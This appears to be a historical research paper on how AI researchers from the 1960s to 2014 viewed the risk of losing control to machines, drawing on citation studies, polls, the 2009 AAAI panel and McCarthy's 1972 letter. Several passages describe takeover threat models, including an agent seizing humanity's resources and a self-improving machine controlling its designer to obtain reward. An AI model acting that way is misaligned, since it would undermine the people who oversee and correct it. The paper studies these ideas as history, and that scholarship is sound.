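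Responses came quickly, and not all were favourable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, report that Waser argued in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", so that highly capable systems would tend to become ethical. Hall had made a similar argument in 2007, on the grounds that powerful systems would gain from trade. Russell and Norvig cited Omohundro in 2009 to support their own warning. EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* lists among its references a paper on the drives and catastrophic risks that Carl Shulman wrote for MIRI in 2010. In 2012 Bostrom refined Omohundro's argument into the idea of instrumental convergence.

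The pre-2014 citations include at least one dismissal, one endorsement in a main venue, and two uses outside the main venues. Apart from Russell and Norvig, most of the people involved were outside mainstream AI. Russell recalled in *Human Compatible* that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but that these people were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". The citations are consistent with his recollection, though he was describing people he knew, not reporting a count.

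Waser's reply shows that someone with objections could get them published. It depended on an audience that was already discussing advanced AI, as we would expect if people tend to criticize ideas they are already paying attention to. A pre-2014 reply to Omohundro from a planning or vision researcher would be better evidence about the mainstream.

Public interest brought more critics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares name six people who had disputed the argument or doubted that anyone could predict such machines, and four of them wrote in 2014 or 2015. A later dismissal, *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), is a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University. Its author found Omohundro's paper through a Vox article about the dangers of AI. A conventional citation index would probably not include the post.

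The same argument also began to appear in more conventional outlets. According to the news article *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* had just published a study by Omohundro on the safety of autonomous systems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented a paper at an AAAI workshop. Their paper mathematically models an agent that acts in several regions of a universe and can move resources between them. If the agent's goals don't depend on what happens in the region where people live, it loses nothing by taking resources from there, and it gains whenever it can use them elsewhere. It will trade with people only as long as it gains more from trade than from force.

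Their paper also shows why a coder should classify passages rather than whole papers. They endorse Omohundro's conclusion in the introduction, later base a model on it, and cite Waser to disagree with him.

### Missing records, missing citations and small numbers

Indexes handle older and less conventional works badly. A library at Virginia Tech catalogues *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as technical report 05-3, while other records date the article to 1966. One database lists Omohundro's paper in the main proceedings of the first AGI conference, and another lists it under a workshop at that conference. Unless someone merges a work's records, a search for one will miss citations attached to the others.

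Even good modern data have gaps. Catalini and colleagues could match only 64% of the citations in the immunology articles they studied to full bibliographic details. Lamers and colleagues left out everything published before 1998 because so few full texts were available, and most of the AI literature relevant here is older than that. For the proceedings of the 1970s, a historian may have to go through the printed reference lists by hand.

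Reprints can put a citation in the wrong period. A 2016 collection edited by Susan Schneider includes Chalmers's paper on the singularity, so an index could count his 2010 citation of Good a second time and date it after *Superintelligence*.

Some ideas spread without a citation to the person who had them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a machine trying to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might consume the Earth to build more computers. They cite Russell and Norvig's textbook for it, so an index would count the citation toward the textbook. Minsky's example is plainly about losing control, so at least one of the field's founders had thought about the danger. A count of citations to his own papers could easily miss this.

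Coders also make mistakes. In the study by Lamers and colleagues, two people only had to decide whether each sentence expressed disagreement, and they gave the same answer 85.5% of the time. They agreed on 95.8% of the sentences containing "no consensus" but on only 64% of those containing "questionable". Agreement would probably be lower with four codes and older texts, in which authors often disagreed politely.

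A small error rate matters a lot when dismissals are rare. Suppose a historian collects 200 citation contexts and 1.7% of them, or about three, are real dismissals. A program that wrongly flags just 2% of the others will add about four false ones, so more than half the dismissals it reports will be mistakes. Lamers and colleagues ran into this problem, since both of their checkers accepted only 61.6% of the sentences from their original 65 searches. A language model could do the first sorting, but someone would have to test it on hand-coded passages from the period and read everything it flagged. For a few hundred passages, reading them all would be simpler.

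The main venues before 2014 may contain far fewer citations than that. If a historian found 30 and none was a dismissal, the true share of dismissals among such citations could still be almost 10%. She could get a larger sample by pooling the citations of every work on her list, but when an author cites Good, Wiener and Moravec in one paragraph, the three citations reflect a single opinion.

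## What researchers answered when they were asked

A questionnaire about loss of control prompts researchers to give their views, whether or not a journal would print them. But people can misunderstand a question or throw the form away.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported the earliest known poll on the subject near the end of *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an overview of the field published in *Nature* in February 1973. The poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

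The answers Michie received in 1972 are hard to reconcile with Bostrom's claim that the pioneers mostly did not countenance the possibility of risk. At least in that year, many people in or near the field acknowledged the possibility when asked. Most of them were also optimistic, telling Michie that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

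For a long time it was unclear whether Michie had run the poll himself or was passing on someone else's results. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a research project that collects forecasts about AI, leaves the question open. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, uses archival papers to show that Michie ran it himself. Michie presented the questionnaire to the participants at the Villa Serbelloni meeting in June 1972 and later distributed it to the 67.

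Michie left out most of what a reader needs to interpret the result. He doesn't say how he chose the 67, and he knew the field well enough that he could easily have filled the list with friends and former colleagues. He doesn't say whether the answers were anonymous. If they weren't, a worried researcher might have hidden her worry from a prominent colleague even when asked. He also doesn't say how many people answered the takeover question.

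Michie also asked how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. One person chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint these figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents, so the figures are almost certainly numbers of people. If so, nearly everyone answered this question. The takeover question may have had fewer replies, since Michie describes its result as coming from "those replying" to it.

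Another difficulty is that "takeover" is ambiguous. It could mean that machines seize power against people's wishes, or that people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Both would be control risk as defined here. But some people may have understood the word more mildly. In a 1974 magazine article, four American researchers wrote of "increased machine takeover of human tasks", meaning that machines would do people's jobs. Michie's phrase "human affairs" makes this meaning less likely but doesn't rule it out. "Substantial" is vague too, since a person could use it for a likely event or for an unlikely one with terrible consequences.

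### What the poll implies about the silence

Despite these gaps, the poll can be used to estimate how much published work understates concern. Suppose half of those who answered the takeover question saw more than a negligible risk, and none of them ever published on it. The table shows the result for three possible numbers of replies.

| Replies to the takeover question | People who saw a real risk | Share of all 67 | Highest plausible chance that such a person would publish on it | Probability that a silent author saw a real risk, starting from 0.50 |
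|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 45% | 10% | 0.48 |
| 40 | 20 | 30% | 14% | 0.46 |
| 20 | 10 | 15% | 26% | 0.43 |

The fourth column gives the highest chance of publishing that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with nobody having published. The last column applies Bayes' theorem to that chance, assuming that people who saw no risk never published on it. In every row, finding nothing by an author on control risk should hardly change the view of a historian who started with no idea what the author thought. The earlier worked example used invented chances of a mention, and the figures in the fourth column are the nearest thing to measured ones.

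It is only a rough bound. Michie did not name the 67 in his article, so nobody can use it to look up what they published, and no count of AI papers covers the early 1970s in any detail. Michie is a partial exception to the silence, because he published the poll in *Nature*, a leading scientific journal though not one of AI's main venues. The sample may also have been unusually interested in the long-term future. The result applies to 1972, and researchers who entered the field in the 1990s may have thought quite differently.

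Some respondents may also have formed an opinion only because they were asked for one, as with the NeurIPS statements. We therefore can't assume that everyone who ticked "substantial" was already worried, or that everyone who ticked "negligible" had rejected the idea. The poll gives only an upper limit on how many researchers were worried before they were asked.

The dates give some support to postponement. Of the 62 answers, 44 put human-level machines 50 years away or more. Michie didn't publish a table combining the two questions, but the totals suggest that some people saw a real risk and thought it distant. If 60 people answered the takeover question, about 30 of them saw a real risk. Only 18 people expected human-level machines within 20 years, and at most five skipped the question about dates, so at least seven of those 30 must have thought the machines were 50 or more years away.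 If only 40 people answered the takeover question, there may have been no such people, because the 18 and the five could account for all 20 who saw a risk.

### Firschein's forecasting study

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) was published at IJCAI, the field's main conference, in the same year as Michie's article. According to AI Impacts, it includes a table apparently drawn from the same survey. Later compilers counted the table as a separate poll, which Grace thinks was an accident. The table is the first place to look for the counts missing from Michie's article.

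Most of the IJCAI paper is about the team's own forecasting exercise. They listed products that AI might make possible and ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. The team asked when each product would reach the prototype stage and the market, and whether its applications and effects on society were possible and desirable.

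Firschein and colleagues retold the study for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974). They had started by presenting 21 products to a workshop of engineers in San Francisco, along with a made-up story about a company choosing what to sell. Forty-one AI experts took part in the Delphi study. The products included a talking typewriter, a robot tutor, an automatic diagnostician and an "automated intelligence system" that would monitor streams of data and draw conclusions from them. The team reported that prototypes of most of these were expected between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s.

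Among the possible harms, Firschein and colleagues mentioned lost jobs, governments using the machines to monitor citizens, decisions being made by fewer people, and complete dependence on machines for tasks such as economic forecasting. They also warned that a strong, fast and unpredictable robot could injure people, especially children. They suggested a review board, similar to those in medicine, that could recommend legislation and set safety standards.

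None of this is quite control risk, although dependence on machines comes close. The abstract of the IJCAI paper opens by calling machines "still remote" from human-level thought, then turns to the products that seemed nearer. It in a sense postpones the subject of human-level machines, but it doesn't describe them as a future danger.

The two polls were taken about a year apart and covered much the same field. About half of those who answered Michie's question about an ultimate takeover saw a real risk. Firschein and colleagues asked about particular products, and the discussion turned to jobs, surveillance and accidents. NeurIPS authors responded in much the same way in 2020 when the organisers asked about the impact of their own papers. Researchers seem to match the scale of their answers to the scale of the question, so a poll about products is weak evidence of how they viewed the long-term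 future.

The IJCAI paper by Firschein and colleagues appeared in a main venue but doesn't seem to have started a discussion. In 2016 the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery listed just one citation of it, though the database may have missed a few.

### Thirty years without a poll

Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI from the three decades after Michie's. So there is no known poll to compare with the main venues for most of the period in which they were silent. There are no known answers to a question like Michie's from the researchers who built expert systems in the 1980s or developed statistical learning in the 1990s.

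In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked the audience 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. The audience included all the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results and published those for three questions, all about timing. In one, 50 of 123 people said it would take more than 50 years for machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said machines would never be able to.

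The 41% who answered "never" were presumably not hiding any concern about control risk, since they didn't expect machines that intelligent. Of the other 41%, who gave late dates, some may have thought the danger was real but could wait, and others that there would be no danger even then. A question about risk would have separated these two groups, but none of the three published results is about risk.

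### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The clearest statement of rejection comes from AAAI, the field's professional association. In 2008 its president convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. Its members included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Dietterich and Oren Etzioni, who had written the 1994 "call to arms" on safe software agents with Daniel Weld. AAAI did not word the panel's task neutrally. It asked the members to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

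The panel talked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. The two chairs chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed how different the situations were. The biologists had needed to act urgently on a new technique, while AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

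One of three subgroups, on "pace, concerns, control", reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and efforts to guide the behaviour of autonomous systems. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists were comfortable about them.

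The AAAI panel's scepticism fits the definition of rejection better than anything in Michie's poll, because the panellists had looked at the arguments before they judged them. It also shows that leading researchers could reject control risk without publishing papers against it. But the panellists had looked at the arguments because AAAI asked them to. A panellist who was sceptical in 2009 might have had no opinion in 1990, so we can't infer from the report why she had been silent until then.

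The word "overall" may also cover a good deal of disagreement. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote or numbers, and some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and find out how likely it was. The panel as a whole thought it valuable to study ways of verifying what complex systems might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes.

An association also has reasons to sound calm in public. Some panellists felt that there was a sense of urgency among non-experts at the time, with a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity. They wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. A worried member could have supported that focus without mentioning her worry. No evidence has emerged that anyone did, but a report written partly to reassure the public would be unlikely to contain it.

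The association's 2009 document was an interim report, and it was still called one when a book on the singularity reprinted it as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012). The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, also published in 2009, expressed a good deal more concern than the report did.

Etzioni's case shows why it is risky to infer a researcher's attitude from one publication. In a 1994 paper he argued for agents that avoid harm, but he later sat on a panel that was sceptical about loss of control. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, he wrote an article headed "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that he criticised Bostrom's reliance on surveys and offered a survey of his own. These views are consistent,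 since a program that deletes the wrong file is a different problem from a machine that outwits its makers. But a historian who had only the 1994 paper might have concluded that he was worried about loss of control.

### Kruel's emails

In 2011, Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on the online forum LessWrong, began emailing researchers questions about the risks of AI. In his standard message, reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, he told them that he wanted to estimate "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI", that he was not a journalist, and that he hoped to publish their answers on a community blog.

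According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 experts. Among those who gave full numerical answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AI roughly as good as humans was 2035, yet most respondents seem to have found it implausible that such AI would lead to human extinction. People who expect such AI fairly soon and don't expect a catastrophe are closer to rejecting the concern than to postponing it. However, extinction is only the worst possible result of losing control, so someone could find it implausible and still take the risk of losing control seriously.

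Kruel also asked about awareness of the risks, which bears directly on indifference. Pollsters usually ask people for their own opinions, and anyone who answers has by then at least heard of the idea. Asking how much their colleagues know avoids that problem. If most of the experts said that people around them had barely heard of the arguments, this would support indifference even if the experts themselves had firm opinions. Their replies would still be impressions, and an expert who thinks the danger silly may consider low awareness adequate.

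The replies are less useful for finding concerns that researchers kept to themselves. Kruel wanted to publish them, so a researcher who kept her worries out of journals to protect her reputation had the same reason to keep them off a blog. The 37 respondents also chose to answer a stranger, and his questions probably appealed more to people already interested in the subject, whether they agreed with him or wanted to correct him.

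### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The largest survey from before 2014 is also the most useful, because Müller and Bostrom recorded how many people didn't answer. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups to fill in a short online form and sent up to two reminders. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

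They avoided loaded terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" in the questions. Instead they defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One question asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". These are the average answers for the two bad outcomes:

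| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | "On balance bad" | "Extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 13% | 18% |

The overall figures are a poor guide to AI researchers in general. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended. The most cited authors, who are closer to the researchers who published in the main venues, gave on average a 60% chance of a good outcome and a 21% chance of a bad one, including 8% for an existential catastrophe.

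An average of 8% is low, but few people would call an 8% chance of existential catastrophe negligible. The average also doesn't show what a typical respondent answered. All 29 could have said 8%, which would mean widespread moderate concern, or three could have said 77% and the other 26 zero, which would mean that nearly everyone had rejected the idea. Müller and Bostrom put the raw data online, so a historian could check which pattern is closer to the actual answers.

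An "extremely bad" outcome in Müller and Bostrom's poll doesn't necessarily mean that people lose control. A respondent might have been thinking of a dictator who uses obedient machines to enslave everyone else. Because the poll asked for probabilities but not for the cause, we can't measure how opinion changed over 40 years by comparing it with Michie's, which named the danger but gave no probabilities.

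The survey gives only limited support to postponement. The median respondent among the most cited authors put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. These dates are late enough that a researcher could leave the problem to the next generation, but well within that generation's lifetime. Across all four groups, only 4% said the chance would never reach 50%. At AI@50, six or seven years earlier, ten times that share had answered "never" to a more demanding question. Müller and Bostrom's respondents may have been more optimistic about AI, or people who thought it impossible may not have replied.

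### The people who didn't reply

Of the 100 most cited authors, 71 did not reply to a form with seven short questions. Their silence raises some of the same questions as the silence of the literature. But unlike the author of a paper on speech recognition, each had been asked directly about the future of AI. Some were probably busy or never opened the email, and others may have thought the subject beneath them.

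Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked AI in 1972, explained why he refused to take part. He told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time", and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Dreyfus was a critic of AI rather than a researcher in it, but an AI researcher who agreed with him would have had the same reason to ignore the questionnaire, and the results would then have left out that researcher's view.

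Müller and Bostrom tried to get skeptics to respond. In their letter, they asked people to take part "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, and warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody did. But they also said in the letter that Bostrom would use the answers in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. That title introduced two loaded words, although they had kept such words out of the questions.

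Müller and Bostrom also checked whether non-respondents would have answered differently. They picked 28 of them at random, 17 from the most cited authors and 11 from the philosophy conference, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, two of them from the most cited group. Müller and Bostrom compared these late replies with the earlier ones and found no sign that non-respondents expected the machines to come later, but acknowledged that three people were too few for a confident judgment.

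The check covered only the dates, not whether the outcome would be good or bad. It also missed the people most likely to differ, because 25 of the 28 still didn't answer. People who reply only after a second round of emails may have more in common with those who replied at once than with those who never replied.

If the 71 authors who didn't respond had all put the chance of an existential catastrophe at zero, the average for the whole group would have fallen from 8% to about 2%. If they had all said 2%, it would have been just under 4%. In principle their answers could also have raised the average, although Dreyfus's reply suggests that dismissive people were more likely not to respond. The survey shows that a fair number of prominent researchers would assign some probability to disaster when asked, but not that most of them would.

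### A comparison with climate research

Climate researchers have measured a similar gap on a much larger scale. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers on global warming or global climate change by whether they took a position on humans as the cause. They found no position in 66.4% of the abstracts. They then asked authors to rate their own papers, and the authors rated only 35.5% as taking no position.

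The share of apparently neutral papers fell by nearly half when the people rating them knew the whole paper. The comparison isn't exact, because only about 14% of the authors the team emailed replied, and their papers may not have been typical. But the drop fits what Prates and colleagues found when they compared the titles and abstracts of AI papers.

The climate ratio does not apply to AI, so it is not evidence that half of the papers silent on control risk took an unstated position on it. Cook and colleagues chose papers on climate change, whose authors had an obvious occasion to mention its cause. Most AI papers were about search, vision or logic, and their authors had no such occasion to mention control risk. If these researchers rated their own papers today, nearly all would presumably say, correctly, that the paper took no position on losing control.

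The authors were also rating their papers, not their opinions. A climate scientist who was certain that people were warming the planet should still have marked a paper as neutral if it didn't address the cause. The fall from 66.4% to 35.5% therefore measures positions that papers express but their abstracts leave out. It doesn't measure how often researchers hold opinions that they leave out of their papers, and Michie's poll is the only early evidence of that in AI.

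Silence may also have meant different things in the two fields. Among the climate papers that took a position, about 97% agreed that humans were causing the warming, whether the team or the papers' own authors rated them. Climate researchers could leave the point out because their readers already accepted it. AI researchers had no such agreement in 1972, when Michie's respondents were split about evenly, so we can't infer the views of those who stayed silent from the few who wrote about the danger.

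## What letters, memos and conference files show

Donald Michie's poll recorded researchers' answers but not their reasons. Letters and conference files supply some of those reasons for a few of the researchers. On 11 June 1972 ten men began a five-day meeting at the Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss what intelligent machines might do to society. Powell reconstructed the meeting from the files of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded it, and the papers of Michie, who organised it. The only earlier historical work she knew of that mentioned the meeting got an important fact wrong.

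### Ten men on Lake Como

Michie had been in touch with the Foundation since August 1970. He first wanted to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker" ("machine intelligence" was his preferred name for AI). According to Powell, Michie planned to discuss possible threats to man, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's intellectual self-image.

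Nine of the ten worked in computing. John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, and Cordell Green came from Stanford, John Alan Robinson from Syracuse, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London, and Michie from Edinburgh. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Nilsson was also invited but couldn't come.

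The reading Michie chose included Good's article on the ultraintelligent machine, a new paper by Joseph Weizenbaum on the computer's impact on society, and a 1971 paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had recently left Edinburgh. Gregory argued that whether a machine should act as a judge, for example, was a moral question that measuring outcomes couldn't settle. Some people may not have done the reading, but anyone who did had met the idea of an intelligence explosion by June 1972, so ignorance of it can't explain their later silence.

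Green wrote an outline of what the group discussed. Powell found it among Michie's papers, and these are the risks she reports from it:

- loss of freedom, as people hand decisions over to machines
- loss of control, because people can't understand complex systems
- automatic networks that run cities and disregard human values
- computer aids for "political megalomaniacs"
- tyranny within democracies, through better ways of watching, persuading and coercing people
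- "cut-throat" international competition in machine intelligence

The loss of control in Green's outline comes close to control risk. In the *Nature* article that reported his poll, Michie explained how it might happen. Cities would link the computers that ran their telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banks. The networks would later gain the ability to plan and make decisions, as a by-product of AI research on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This isn't quite control risk as defined here, because such a network need not be as intelligent as a person.

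Michie's article doesn't mention the megalomaniacs, the tyranny or the international competition. He may have lacked space or thought that politics didn't belong in *Nature*. Either way, he wrote about the danger of losing control in the article and left the political dangers in the files. We would expect the opposite if he had been hiding a worry about loss of control.

The group mostly proposed more research as a remedy, such as work on programs that could analyse other programs. Green's outline also suggested that governments might monitor and control access to large databases, to keep megalomaniacs from using them. Powell points out that the participants largely refused to consider whether the risks were a reason to limit their own work. They also discussed people merging with computers to form "mixed societies", which Green listed as controversial rather than as a risk.

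At the end they all signed a cautious conclusion. They agreed that developments in computing and automation were already having important social consequences, but thought machine intelligence would take more time to develop "to any significant degree". They didn't commit to any further work on the subject.

The men talked about the risks for five days, and their conclusion reads most naturally as postponement. They did not jointly dismiss the risks, and it would be inaccurate to call them indifferent. However, a statement that ten people are willing to sign tends to leave out whatever they disagreed about.

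### Michie's attempts to meet again

In 1973 Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study in which he would consult the same group, although Balfour had told him there "seemed rather little support" for the idea. He then tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai (Spetses) in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he had trouble finding money and participants.

By the mid-1970s, according to Powell, Michie was discussing the subject mainly with the banker Balfour and was inviting people from outside AI, including an Oxford historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised it again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977. He also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh covering the social aspects of AI. Its only preliminary reading was the IJCAI paper in which Firschein and colleagues forecast AI's products.

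The other researchers' reluctance to return is the nearest thing to indifference in these files. They had heard the arguments and may not have cared enough to come back, or they may have already concluded that it was too early and seen no reason to travel to Greece to discuss it again. Letters turning down the invitations might show which it was, but Powell relies here on the correspondence between Michie and Balfour, which records the organiser's frustration but not the other researchers' reasons.

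### Did McCarthy refuse to go?

The earlier mention of the meeting is in Margaret Boden's *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016). Boden, who had served on the AAAI panel of 2008–09, wrote that McCarthy "refused to join them" because he believed it was too soon to speculate. A reader who trusted her would conclude that one of the field's founders wouldn't discuss the subject.

Powell corrects this using the Rockefeller files, where a conference document lists McCarthy as an expert speaker. She concludes that he attended. But the document contains biographies of the participants, so the organisers could have prepared it in advance, and it may show only that they expected him. His signature on the joint conclusion would be better proof, and Powell says the whole group signed it.

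McCarthy did not refuse to discuss the subject. On 21 April 1972 he wrote Michie a letter setting out, in eleven numbered points, what he would argue at the meeting. In the last point he doubted that the conference would be much use and added, "We may just waste each other's time." Perhaps Boden had heard about these doubts and, more than forty years later, remembered them as a refusal. That is a guess, but it would explain why she was wrong about his attendance and partly right about his opinion.

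Powell makes a smaller mistake in placing McCarthy at MIT. He wrote to Michie under the heading of Stanford's computer science department, ten years after leaving MIT.

More importantly, she quotes McCarthy as saying that it was "too early to speculate", and her footnote cites the page of Boden's book that she had just corrected. The phrase doesn't appear in his letter, in which he speculates quite freely.

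### McCarthy's letter of April 1972

McCarthy thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. He estimated that this would take between five and five hundred years, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. He didn't expect machines to stop at the human level, since a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent as soon as someone ran it on the next generation of computer. He therefore agreed with Good's main premise, that machines could far surpass people.

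He then dismissed two fears he associated with science fiction. The first was that robots would come to want freedom or power. He thought this unlikely because giving them human motives would take deliberate effort, and it would be easier and better to write programs that tell people how to achieve their goals within given constraints. The second was that people would hand decisions to computers and get a nasty surprise. He thought people could devise safeguards to make sure they understood the consequences before acting on a computer's advice.

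The eighth point is much less reassuring. McCarthy favoured working out how intelligence operates and programming it, but researchers might instead build a system that improves itself in ways nobody understands. He wrote that this could be dangerous without precautions. A machine that aims to get its designer to press a reward button might do this more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

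This is control risk, and McCarthy explained how it might come about. It also counts against what he had said about robots and power, because a machine doesn't have to be given a wish for power if controlling its designer is a good way of getting the button pressed. Omohundro made a more general version of that argument in 2008. But McCarthy added that the efforts of his day were too primitive to be dangerous.

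In his next point, McCarthy wrote that policy on machines of human intelligence or better "can wait till we know more about it". He reasoned that by the time people understood intelligence well enough to build it, they would know more about what each policy would lead to, and could also ask the machine. Asking the machine helps only if people can trust its answer, and a machine that had learned to control its designer would be a poor source of advice on controlling machines. McCarthy presumably had in mind a machine that its makers understood.

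### The memo of 1973

McCarthy returned to the subject in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memo for a meeting connected with the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon agency that funded much of American AI research. The memo is unsigned, but it comes from McCarthy's directory on the Stanford laboratory's computer. Its author also calls for separating "epistemological" from "heuristic" problems, which he says he proposed in earlier papers. In his *Nature* article, Michie credits that distinction to McCarthy and Patrick Hayes.

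In the memo, McCarthy wrote that it will be possible to keep AI from "getting out of hand if people want to do so". He considered AI less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology, because nobody would gain by building an uncontrollable machine, even in a war. He saw the main danger as the successful use of AI by "the bad guys". He thought there was little anyone could or should do for now, because the technology for keeping AI under control should be based on a better understanding of intelligence.

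The argument that nobody would gain covers only people who lose control on purpose. A designer who misjudged a self-improving system could still build it, despite having nothing to gain from losing control. McCarthy had described that case to Michie a year earlier but didn't mention it here.

The table matches the main points in both documents to the attitudes defined at the start.

| Document | McCarthy's view | Closest attitude |
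|---|---|---|
| Letter | Robots won't want power unless someone programs them to | Rejection of this version of the danger |
| Letter | Safeguards can prevent surprises when people follow a computer's advice | Rejection of this version of the danger |
| Letter | A self-improving machine might control its designer, but present ones are too primitive | Postponement |
| Letter | Policy can wait until people know more | Postponement |
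| Letter | The conference may waste everyone's time | Indifference, if read alone; it follows from postponement |
| Memo | People can keep AI in hand if they want to | Rejection, provided that people take care |
| Memo | Methods of control have to wait for a better understanding of intelligence | Postponement |

McCarthy had thought about several versions of the danger and had an opinion on each, so he clearly wasn't indifferent. He rejected some of them, but not the self-improving machine. Overall, he favored postponing the problem and was quite confident that people would manage when the time came.

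McCarthy's case for postponement was unusual because he did not say that the danger was distant. For all he knew, it was five years away. He wanted to wait because nobody understood intelligence well enough to design the controls. Anyone who looks for postponement in polls would expect it to appear as late dates for human-level machines, but McCarthy could honestly have given almost any date.

McCarthy's case also shows how little a technical paper can reveal about its author's views. Michie's reading list for the meeting included a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Hayes, and Powell notes that it contains nothing about social implications. A historian who had only that paper could not have guessed that, three years later, McCarthy would describe how a machine might take control of its maker.

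### Was "too early" an excuse?

Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous when they said that 1972 was too early to speculate. She thinks they were motivated partly by threats to their funding and partly by their own politically informed speculation about the future. If she is right about the funding, some participants who seemed to be postponing the question may have been withholding their concerns.

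Powell has a point about the inconsistency. The participants forecast dates, listed risks and suggested remedies, so they can't have thought it too early to speculate. But McCarthy could consistently speculate about a danger while thinking it too early to act, as he did in his letter. The words that would make him inconsistent come from Boden, and the letter is better evidence of what he thought. Powell is also right that McCarthy's faith in AI as a source of policy advice was itself speculative, but that only makes him overconfident.

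The evidence about funding mostly concerns Michie. The chairman of Britain's Science Research Council had asked for an independent report on AI by someone outside the field. The mathematician James Lighthill (1973) wrote it after two months of reading the literature and talking and writing to researchers. He wanted money to go to biomedical and industrial applications instead of building robots, and he was especially critical of Michie's research. The report came out in 1973, but Michie already knew to expect trouble in February 1972, when he wrote in a letter that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it".

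Powell compares Michie's plans before and after the threat. In April 1971, by her account, he framed the meeting entirely around dangers. By the time the group reported, it had also discussed benefits, such as computer aids for artists and composers, and the title had changed from "social responsibility" to "social implications". She suggests that Michie may have broadened the meeting to defend his field.

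It is plausible that Lighthill's report influenced Michie, but the evidence is thin. Gregory's 1971 paper, which Michie sent to the Foundation with his request for money, already had "social implications" in its title, so the new title may have had nothing to do with Lighthill. Green, who wrote the list of benefits, worked in California. The date of the earlier plan also needs checking, because Powell's footnote for it leads to correspondence from April 1975. This may be a slip, or the same folder may hold older letters. But if Michie was describing his 1971 plan from memory four years later, the comparison is much weaker. Powell writes only that the report "might have influenced" him, which is more cautious than her abstract.

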